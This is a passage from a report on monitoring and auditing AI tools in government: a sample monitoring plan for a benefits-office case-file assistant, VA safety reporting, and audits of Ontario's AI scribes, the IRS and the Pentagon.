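Staff were using the tools in patient care. They had shared 135 prompts, or instructions for the tools, in one internal app, and 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes or summarising care. But the reporting form had no category for AI, so someone might record harm to a patient without mentioning the tool. The department also had no way to identify records that staff had written with AI. In 2025, its patient-safety centre had asked for an AI category, but the Defense Department, which shares the system, had not formally decided.

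In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) warned that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The service then gave patient-safety staff a place on the committee that assesses AI. By April 2027, it aims to add the category and train staff to report AI-related events.

Australian agencies must give staff and the public ways to report AI safety concerns, and a senior executive or governance body must oversee the response. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* defines an incident to cover the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction. Caseworkers could therefore report harm from the slow queue even if the software was working as designed.

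The benefits office could add an AI category to its existing form at little cost. It should also record which version of the assistant produced each summary, so that an analyst can find other files with the same fault.

### Teams that combine different knowledge

When an appeal reveals a missing doctor's letter, a caseworker can explain why the letter mattered, an analyst can look for similar files, and a lawyer can advise whether the office must reopen old decisions. The VA Office of Inspector General (2025) has a similar team for its own AI, a subcommittee of senior leaders and subject experts that examines each proposed use in detail. The Inspector General's office also requires a clear monitoring plan before a tool is used.

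The German officials thought well of mixed teams, but the other evidence for them comes mostly from problems that arose without them. At VA, for example, AI leaders introduced the chat tools for clinical work without coordinating with the patient-safety centre, whose AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office. A team also needs one person who can decide when its members disagree.

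### A monitoring plan for the case-file assistant

The plan below fits on one page. The head of the benefits office owns the assistant, and the people in the table must act without waiting for her. The thresholds are invented, but an office can calculate its own from its caseload and the size of the change it wants to detect.

| Signal | Threshold | Person responsible | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
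| Wrong decisions among 100 claims decided again each month | Running total reaches five | Quality manager | Five working days | Look for the cause; meanwhile, caseworkers read the whole file for the affected kind of claim |
| Faulty summaries of 200 test files, monthly and after any change to the model, instructions or law | Six more than last time | Technical lead | One working day | Return to the last version that passed, or switch the assistant off |
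| Cases in which the caseworker opened the original documents before deciding | Fewer than 80% in a month | Operations manager | Ten working days | Test reviewers with planted errors; lower caseload targets if they lack time |
| A new use or team, such as staff sorting claims by summary | One confirmed case | Eligibility team leader | Two working days | Stop the new use until the owner approves an updated assessment |
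| Appeals, complaints and staff reports about faulty summaries | Two similar faults in a month, or one wrongly stopped payment | Appeals manager | One working day for a stopped payment, otherwise five | Correct the case and search for others like it |

If someone misses a deadline, the owner has two working days to decide what to do. If she doesn't decide in time, the office switches to its manual procedure for the affected claims. A missing measurement counts as a crossed threshold. The plan expires after 12 months.

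A new use is the hardest signal to detect because the software may work as before. The Australian technical standard recommends tracing how staff use a system's outputs, and notes that watching them work may reveal more than a survey. The eligibility team leader could sit with two caseworkers each month and ask them to show her how they choose their next claim. An analyst could also compare waiting times. If claims wait 45 days when their summaries list a missing document and 10 days when they don't, staff may be using the summaries to decide which claims to handle first.

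Suppose the team leader discovers the two queues on 3 March. By 5 March she has stopped staff from adding claims to the slow queue. An analyst opens 100 claims already there and finds that 18 are complete, including 12 with a doctor's letter that the summary omitted. The lawyer advises that the impact assessment is out of date. Because the fast queue helps many people, the owner decides not to ban the sorting. She updates the assessment and allows the sorting for three months, provided a clerk checks the original documents in each slow-queue claim within two days.

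Routine monitoring takes about 120 hours a month: 100 to decide claims again, ten to mark test summaries, and ten for logs, observation and reports. That is almost one full-time post. If the assistant saves 20 minutes on each of 60,000 files a year, it saves 20,000 hours, and monitoring uses about 7% of that.

### Central or local control

A VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". A good reason for doing so, which the Just Security article points out, is that an accurate risk assessment requires close knowledge of an agency's routines. A specialist at headquarters could test the assistant thoroughly without learning about the two queues.

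But a local office may not have anyone who can design a test. Langevin warns that agencies with little money may struggle to build the safeguards that richer ones have, even when their tools affect poor people most. If each office writes its own rules, two claimants with the same problem may also get different protection. New South Wales deals with this by making all its agencies use the same assessment. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, the answers to 16 questions automatically determine the risk level and the mandatory actions, so an agency can't decide that no action is needed.

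Central rules don't guarantee compliance. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) describes research that found many Australian agencies were not properly meeting their reporting obligations.

The Just Security article recommends that agencies make the first assessment and a central body review it. Governments could divide decisions about systems in use in a similar way. A local manager should be able to stop a tool at any time, because she sees the harm first. She should need central approval to restart it after a serious failure or to loosen a threshold, because she may need the tool to meet her targets. The central body would need to learn of every crossed threshold within days. Australian agencies share their registers with the Digital Transformation Agency only every six months, which is often enough to spot common problems but not to catch a faulty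 update in time.

### Objections

The full plan takes too much staff time for a small body. A town that handles 600 claims a year would save 200 hours with the assistant but spend 1,440 hours on monitoring. Australia allows small agencies that use little AI to adapt existing documents and give key staff the job of advising colleagues. The town could also share test files with other towns that use the same product. It could decide ten claims a month a second time, which would take 120 hours a year and detect only a large rise in errors, such as from 2% to 6%. If the town can't spare the time for even this smaller plan, it probably shouldn't use the assistant for decisions about benefits.

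Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. If an office checks five signals each month, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will investigate about three false alarms a year. With 50 signals it would investigate about 30, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. The Australian standard suggests severity levels, so that only the most serious alerts interrupt people's work. An office can also drop a signal that has never led to a useful action. But if it raises a threshold just because the alarm keeps going off, it may miss a real decline, so the signal's owner should record the reasons for the change.

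A dashboard can easily become another form to complete. To prevent this, the office can report when each threshold was crossed, when somebody made a decision and what changed, alongside its charts. Once a year, the analyst could also enter a false reading above a threshold without warning her colleagues. If nobody responds by the deadline, the plan isn't working.

Monitoring can delay useful tools. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 Trial* examined time savings, job satisfaction and quality of work. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day. With 3,549 people in the trial, each working day of delay would have meant losing about 1,100 hours. However, the trial focused on central office staff. An agency could let these staff use the tool to draft emails straight away and still require more evidence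 before caseworkers use it on claims.

Staff may reasonably object to the third signal in the plan, because a log of who opened which document can be used to discipline them. They could also make the signal useless by opening every file without reading it. The office can reduce both problems by reporting only team totals and promising not to use the log in performance reviews. Incident reports need similar protection. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events. VA's health service plans both penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI and training on how to report problems. Staff who fear the penalties may not report their own mistakes.

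### Matching effort to current risk

Agencies can't monitor every tool as closely as the case-file assistant, so they need to set priorities. The risk rating from a tool's original approval is a poor basis for doing so because it may be out of date. VA rated Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts medical notes, as high-impact and gave it safeguards. VA's AI leaders thought of the chat tools as search engines, so they didn't give them that rating, even though staff were using them for similar work. As a result, the chat tools didn't get the monitoring that could have shown the rating was wrong.

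Every three months, the benefits office could instead estimate how many uncorrected errors to expect a year, using its current caseload, reliance on summaries, error rate and correction rate. If the estimate were below ten, it might run only the test files each quarter. Between ten and 100, it could add a monthly sample of claims, and above 100 it would use the whole plan. The assistant's estimate rose from six to 540 in two years, so it would have moved through all three levels while its model and official rating stayed the same.

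Some of these numbers will be guesses. If the office doesn't know how often caseworkers rely on the summary, it should assume a high figure until somebody measures it. It should also use the full plan for any tool that can stop a payment, because the estimate ignores how serious each error is. For tools at the lowest level, a manager could choose five at random each year and ask staff to show how they used them that week.

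## What can outside bodies find that agencies miss?

Under the monitoring plan for the case-file assistant, the benefits office checks its own work. If everyone there misreads the same regulation, a second caseworker will repeat the first one's mistake and the monthly figures won't show it. A reviewer from another organisation may read the regulation differently. She also has no backlog to clear, so she loses nothing by recommending that the office switch the assistant off.

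Outside reviewers sometimes find problems that the government already had evidence of. In Ontario, auditors found some of the most serious problems with AI in records that officials held but had not acted on.

### What outsiders can demand

An auditor can ask the benefits office for its folder of monthly test results. A journalist has to learn that the folder exists before she can request it, and the office may refuse. The table shows the usual powers, which vary between countries.

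| Outside body | Main sources of evidence | What it can compel | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Agency records, interviews, sometimes tests | Access to agency records | Recommends, and reports to the legislature |
| US inspector general | The same, plus investigations of misconduct | Agency records, and documents from companies | Recommends, and reports to the agency and Congress |
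| Ombudsman | Complaints and its own investigations | Usually documents and answers from officials | Recommends |
| Court | Evidence from both sides of a case | Documents and testimony relevant to the case | Can overturn a decision or order an agency to stop |
| Journalist | Sources, public records, trying out public tools | Only what freedom of information law gives everyone | Nothing directly |
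| Researcher | Published data, experiments, access that an agency agrees to | The same as a journalist | Nothing directly |

Outsiders with legal access can see much more than those without it. In March 2026 GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025. The IRS kept 65 of them off the public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects, so a journalist relying on that list could have found at most 61. GAO also found that the IRS had contracted for AI tools to help build criminal cases but left them out of the inventory.

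The IRS also has a dedicated watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). It carries out audits, evaluations and investigations, and summarises them for Congress twice a year in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

Journalists and researchers can test a system without special powers if the public can use it. Reporters exposed problems with New York's business chatbot by asking it questions. Nobody outside the benefits office can test the case-file assistant that way, so claimants depend on someone who has a right to see its records.

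### The Ontario audit

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers a provincial civil service of about 55,000 people. The auditors worked from January to November 2025 and published their findings on 12 May 2026. They examined the ministry that leads on AI and Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency.

They interviewed officials, including members of the committee that endorses AI projects. They read the government's AI strategy and its directive on responsible use, compared the strategy with those of other governments, and went through suppliers' bids, security assessments and usage statistics. They also did "detailed testing" on a selection of AI projects from the previous five years, which meant checking the projects against the directive. Their list of methods doesn't include running any of the software.

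The Ontario government's diagram of an AI project's stages ends with "post-endorsement tracking". Ontario had worked out how to approve a system, but according to a note below the diagram, the ministry had not yet set roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking it afterwards.

#### Unapproved AI websites

Ontario had approved only one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat. Between April and August 2025, about 94% of their use of popular generative AI websites was on unapproved ones.

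Over the same months, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI-related websites. The auditors treated 244 of these sites as unsafe or unsecured because Microsoft Defender, a security tool, scored them five or lower on a scale from zero to ten. About 15% of the 244 had inappropriate content unrelated to work. Microsoft also makes the approved chatbot, so it was rating its own competitors. The scores may well be fair, but an independent check of a few sites would have strengthened the finding.

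The ministry's own tools had collected these figures. But the ministry had set no target for Copilot Chat and had not met regularly with senior officials to discuss why staff preferred other sites. It also could not tell what staff did on those sites. The audit therefore shows that many civil servants visited risky sites, but not how many, if any, uploaded a citizen's medical records.

In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at an Ontario hospital meeting. The tool, which a former staff member had used, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

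The approved chatbot's data protection switched on automatically in Microsoft's browser, but staff could bypass it by using Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their work account. A government training course covered the safe use of AI, but only 1,800 staff (3%) had completed it by August 2025.

TIGTA (2025) had similarly advised the IRS to use its network traffic logs to find and restrict staff access to outside generative AI.

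#### AI note-taking for doctors

An *AI scribe* listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Supply Ontario held a competition to choose AI scribe suppliers that doctors and other health workers could buy from, and approved 20. It sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The bidders returned the notes their software produced, and medical professionals from two health organisations compared the notes with the recordings.

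The auditors read the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved suppliers:

| Error in the notes | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording | 17 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information or suggested treatment that nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Missed mental health details in both recordings | 6 of 20 |

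All 20 made at least one of these errors. Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A doctor who read that a year later might not order a scan.

Two recordings are too few to show how often each product makes mistakes in real appointments, and suppliers may have improved their software since. The test could also have overstated the products' accuracy, because Supply Ontario didn't watch the suppliers run it. A supplier could have run a recording ten times and submitted the best note, though each supplier signed a statement that it had not edited the notes.

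The scoring rules explain how such products passed. Supply Ontario required 371 of 530 points for approval but set no minimum for any single criterion. Suppliers could earn 159 points for their presence in Ontario but only 20 for accurate notes and 10 for controls against bias. A supplier that scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and security, which was worth 93 points, could still have reached 407 and won approval.

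Supply Ontario also relied heavily on the suppliers' word. Eleven of the 20 submitted no independent security report or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of security threats and privacy. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario accepted, without asking for evidence, their assurances that they stored patients' data in Canada.

Ontario's doctors had long wanted help with their paperwork, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, and a longer evaluation would have made them wait longer. But Supply Ontario could have required a minimum accuracy score without delaying anyone, because the evaluators had already done the hard part by listening for errors.

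The auditors contrast this with England, where the health service told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare for themselves that their products meet the rules, so registration is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test with recordings.

#### Identity checks by face

Ontario was also preparing a service that would let people prove their identity online by taking a live video of their face. People may later need it to reach social assistance or health programmes online. The government's directive requires tests on representative data. In 2022 the supplier tested the system on 214 people, a group it described as "too small" in its own report. A second test in 2023 covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

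The ministry had not challenged either report and had no plan to test more widely or to monitor bias after launch. If the software rejected older women from one ethnic group more often, for example, the ministry might have learned about it from complaints. The auditors read a test report that the ministry already had and found the gap before the service opened to the public.

#### The government's response

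The auditors made ten recommendations, five to the ministry and five to Supply Ontario. The table lists the main actions they called for, some of which belong to the same recommendation.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Block unsafe AI websites and make sure all staff take the training | Agreed; the ministry says it has blocked high-risk sites |
| Set targets for the use of Copilot Chat | Agreed; about 23,000 staff now use it each month |
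| Check that suppliers test on people who represent Ontario | Agreed; the ministry says a phased launch of the identity service includes tests with diverse users |
| Give security, bias and accuracy more weight in scoring | Refused |
| Set minimum scores for them | Agreed |
| Make scribe software ask users to confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agreed; Supply Ontario will study whether this is feasible |
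| Get independent security reports from scribe suppliers every year | Agreed; now in all current scribe contracts |
| Require live demonstrations in future purchases | Agreed to "consider" them |

Supply Ontario defended its weighting by pointing out that suppliers also had to meet mandatory criteria before the scored stage. But suppliers met those criteria by stating that they complied, so that stage would not have caught one that overstated its security. Minimum scores would probably help more than new weights, because they would stop good marks elsewhere from making up for inaccurate notes.

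Two of the recommendations could add paperwork without improving safety much. A doctor can tick a box to confirm that she has reviewed a note she hasn't read. Similarly, 23,000 people a month may use Copilot Chat and still paste letters into other chatbots. The ministry would learn more by counting visits to unapproved sites, which its tools already record.

### Reading the file or testing the system

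Most audits of government AI examine documents. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) of how the IRS manages the risks of its high-impact AI. IRS managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the quality of the data behind these systems. But only one of the five cases had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents.

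This doesn't show that the data were bad, since the staff may have checked them carefully without recording it. But their successors can't repeat an unrecorded check, and outsiders can't tell whether it happened. The managers acknowledged that better record-keeping would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

The IRS accepted the findings and says it has introduced standard procedures for checking data. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for the safeguards.

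In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that Dutch public bodies had no risk assessment for more than half of the AI systems they used. The US Agriculture Department's inspector general found that critical AI systems at the department did not fully meet security and governance requirements, according to MeriTalk.

Auditors can also ask officials what they know. For an October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten Defense Department components about one AI use each. Seven said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three didn't know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

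GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these problems are among the department's 378 or more uses. The answers also record what officials believed, so seven of them may have been wrong to expect monitoring. The three who said they didn't know are more credible, because officials have little reason to feign ignorance about their own systems.

Testing a system can reveal faults that nobody has written down. Canada's Auditor General put six questions to the national tax agency's chatbot, and it answered two correctly. Six questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. But if the chatbot normally got 90% of such questions right, it would get two or fewer right only about once in 800 tests of this size. Auditors can therefore expose a very bad system with a short test, provided their questions are typical of what people ask.

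The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where an IRS chatbot for people who owe tax gave too little information or failed to recognise the request, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*. The IRS can use that list to fix specific answers. Glover (2026), in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*, reports that TIGTA also recommended that the agency develop a way to measure the accuracy of its collection chats.

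Chatbots are easy to test because anyone can check an answer against the tax rules. A model that selects tax returns for examination is harder to audit, because an auditor can tell whether it chose well only after someone has examined the return. In 2025, TIGTA audited how effectively AI models chose returns. It concluded, as the title of its report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) indicates, that the IRS could make more use of the results of finished examinations.

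These audits are some evidence against Michael Power's prediction that auditors will examine an organisation's controls but not its work. But they are a minority of the audits described here, and two of the three concerned chatbots the public could use.

Document audits can find problems that a test of outputs would miss. For example, checking medical notes for accuracy would not show that a supplier was storing patients' data abroad. Tests of the Australian penalty software also did not reveal that its cancellations were unlawful.

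An auditor at the benefits office should therefore check both the impact assessment and the decisions themselves. She could read the assessment in a morning and notice that it doesn't mention sorting claims. She could then have caseworkers from another office re-decide a random sample of claims. They might find the missing doctors' letters and might also interpret a regulation differently from everyone in the benefits office.

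### The records outsiders need

An auditor checking a decision from two years ago needs the claimant's documents, the summary exactly as the caseworker saw it, and the decision itself. To work out why a summary was wrong, she also needs to know which model and instructions produced it. To judge whether managers responded to problems, she needs dated test results and every earlier version of the impact assessment.

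The office has to save the summaries because the auditor probably can't recreate them, especially if the supplier has retired the model. Files also need a mark showing that AI helped write them. Veterans Affairs had no way to identify such records, so an auditor there would not have known which ones to sample.

Privacy protections can destroy evidence of how staff used a chatbot in a decision. Ontario's protected version of Copilot Chat deletes prompts and responses from the chat history after a certain time. The auditors count this as a safeguard, and it does protect people whose details staff have typed in. But if a caseworker asked the chatbot whether a claimant's story was plausible, the conversation might be deleted before the claimant appealed. The caseworker's office could require staff to copy any exchange that informed a decision into the claim file, and let the rest be deleted.

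US agencies may destroy federal records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, and in August 2026 the Archives issued guidance on AI-related records. Agencies in any country should keep records for longer than faults usually take to emerge. In Robodebt and the unlawful Australian cancellations, faults took about 17 months to emerge. An office that deleted its summaries after a year would have lost the first five months of evidence by then.

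### Late, occasional and rarely binding

Audits describe systems as they were when auditors examined them. Ontario's figures on AI websites ended in August 2025 and became public nine months later. GAO closed its Pentagon survey in August 2025 and published the results 14 months later, though it updated its case summaries to March 2026. By then the department had a new strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. Some of the delay is useful, because auditors use it to check their facts and let the agency respond. But a supplier could replace the model behind the case-file assistant between an auditor's last visit and her report.

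Auditors also return rarely. Ontario's auditors follow up on their recommendations after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank. The auditors have not verified what the ministry says it has done since November 2025, including blocking the websites, and plan to look at this in the two-year follow-up.

Testing AI takes people who understand both the software and the law it applies. An audit office may struggle to employ them because it has to cover all of government. On 25 May 2026 a committee of the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2026) set aside an hour for a closed briefing on the AI audit and three others, which dealt with family support payments, truck drivers' licences and special education. The auditors sensibly borrowed expertise by using the medical evaluators' comments, but this worked only because someone had already done the evaluation.

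Agencies can usually ignore an audit. Supply Ontario accepted only half of the recommendation on how it scores suppliers. Even when an agency agrees with a recommendation, it may not act on it. GAO recommended that the Defense Department address the staffing needs of its responsible AI division. By February 2026, the division had filled three of its ten posts, according to both GAO and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department agreed with the recommendation, but officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured, and GAO's report gives no completion date. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

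There are good reasons not to let auditors give orders. An auditor who told a benefits office to switch off its AI assistant would share responsibility for any backlog that followed, and could hardly judge the result impartially later. Auditors can also misjudge a technology they have examined for only a few months. A legislature could leave the decision with the agency but require it to publish a deadline for each recommendation it accepts and a reason for each one it rejects. If the agency missed a deadline, the legislature could call the responsible official to explain publicly.
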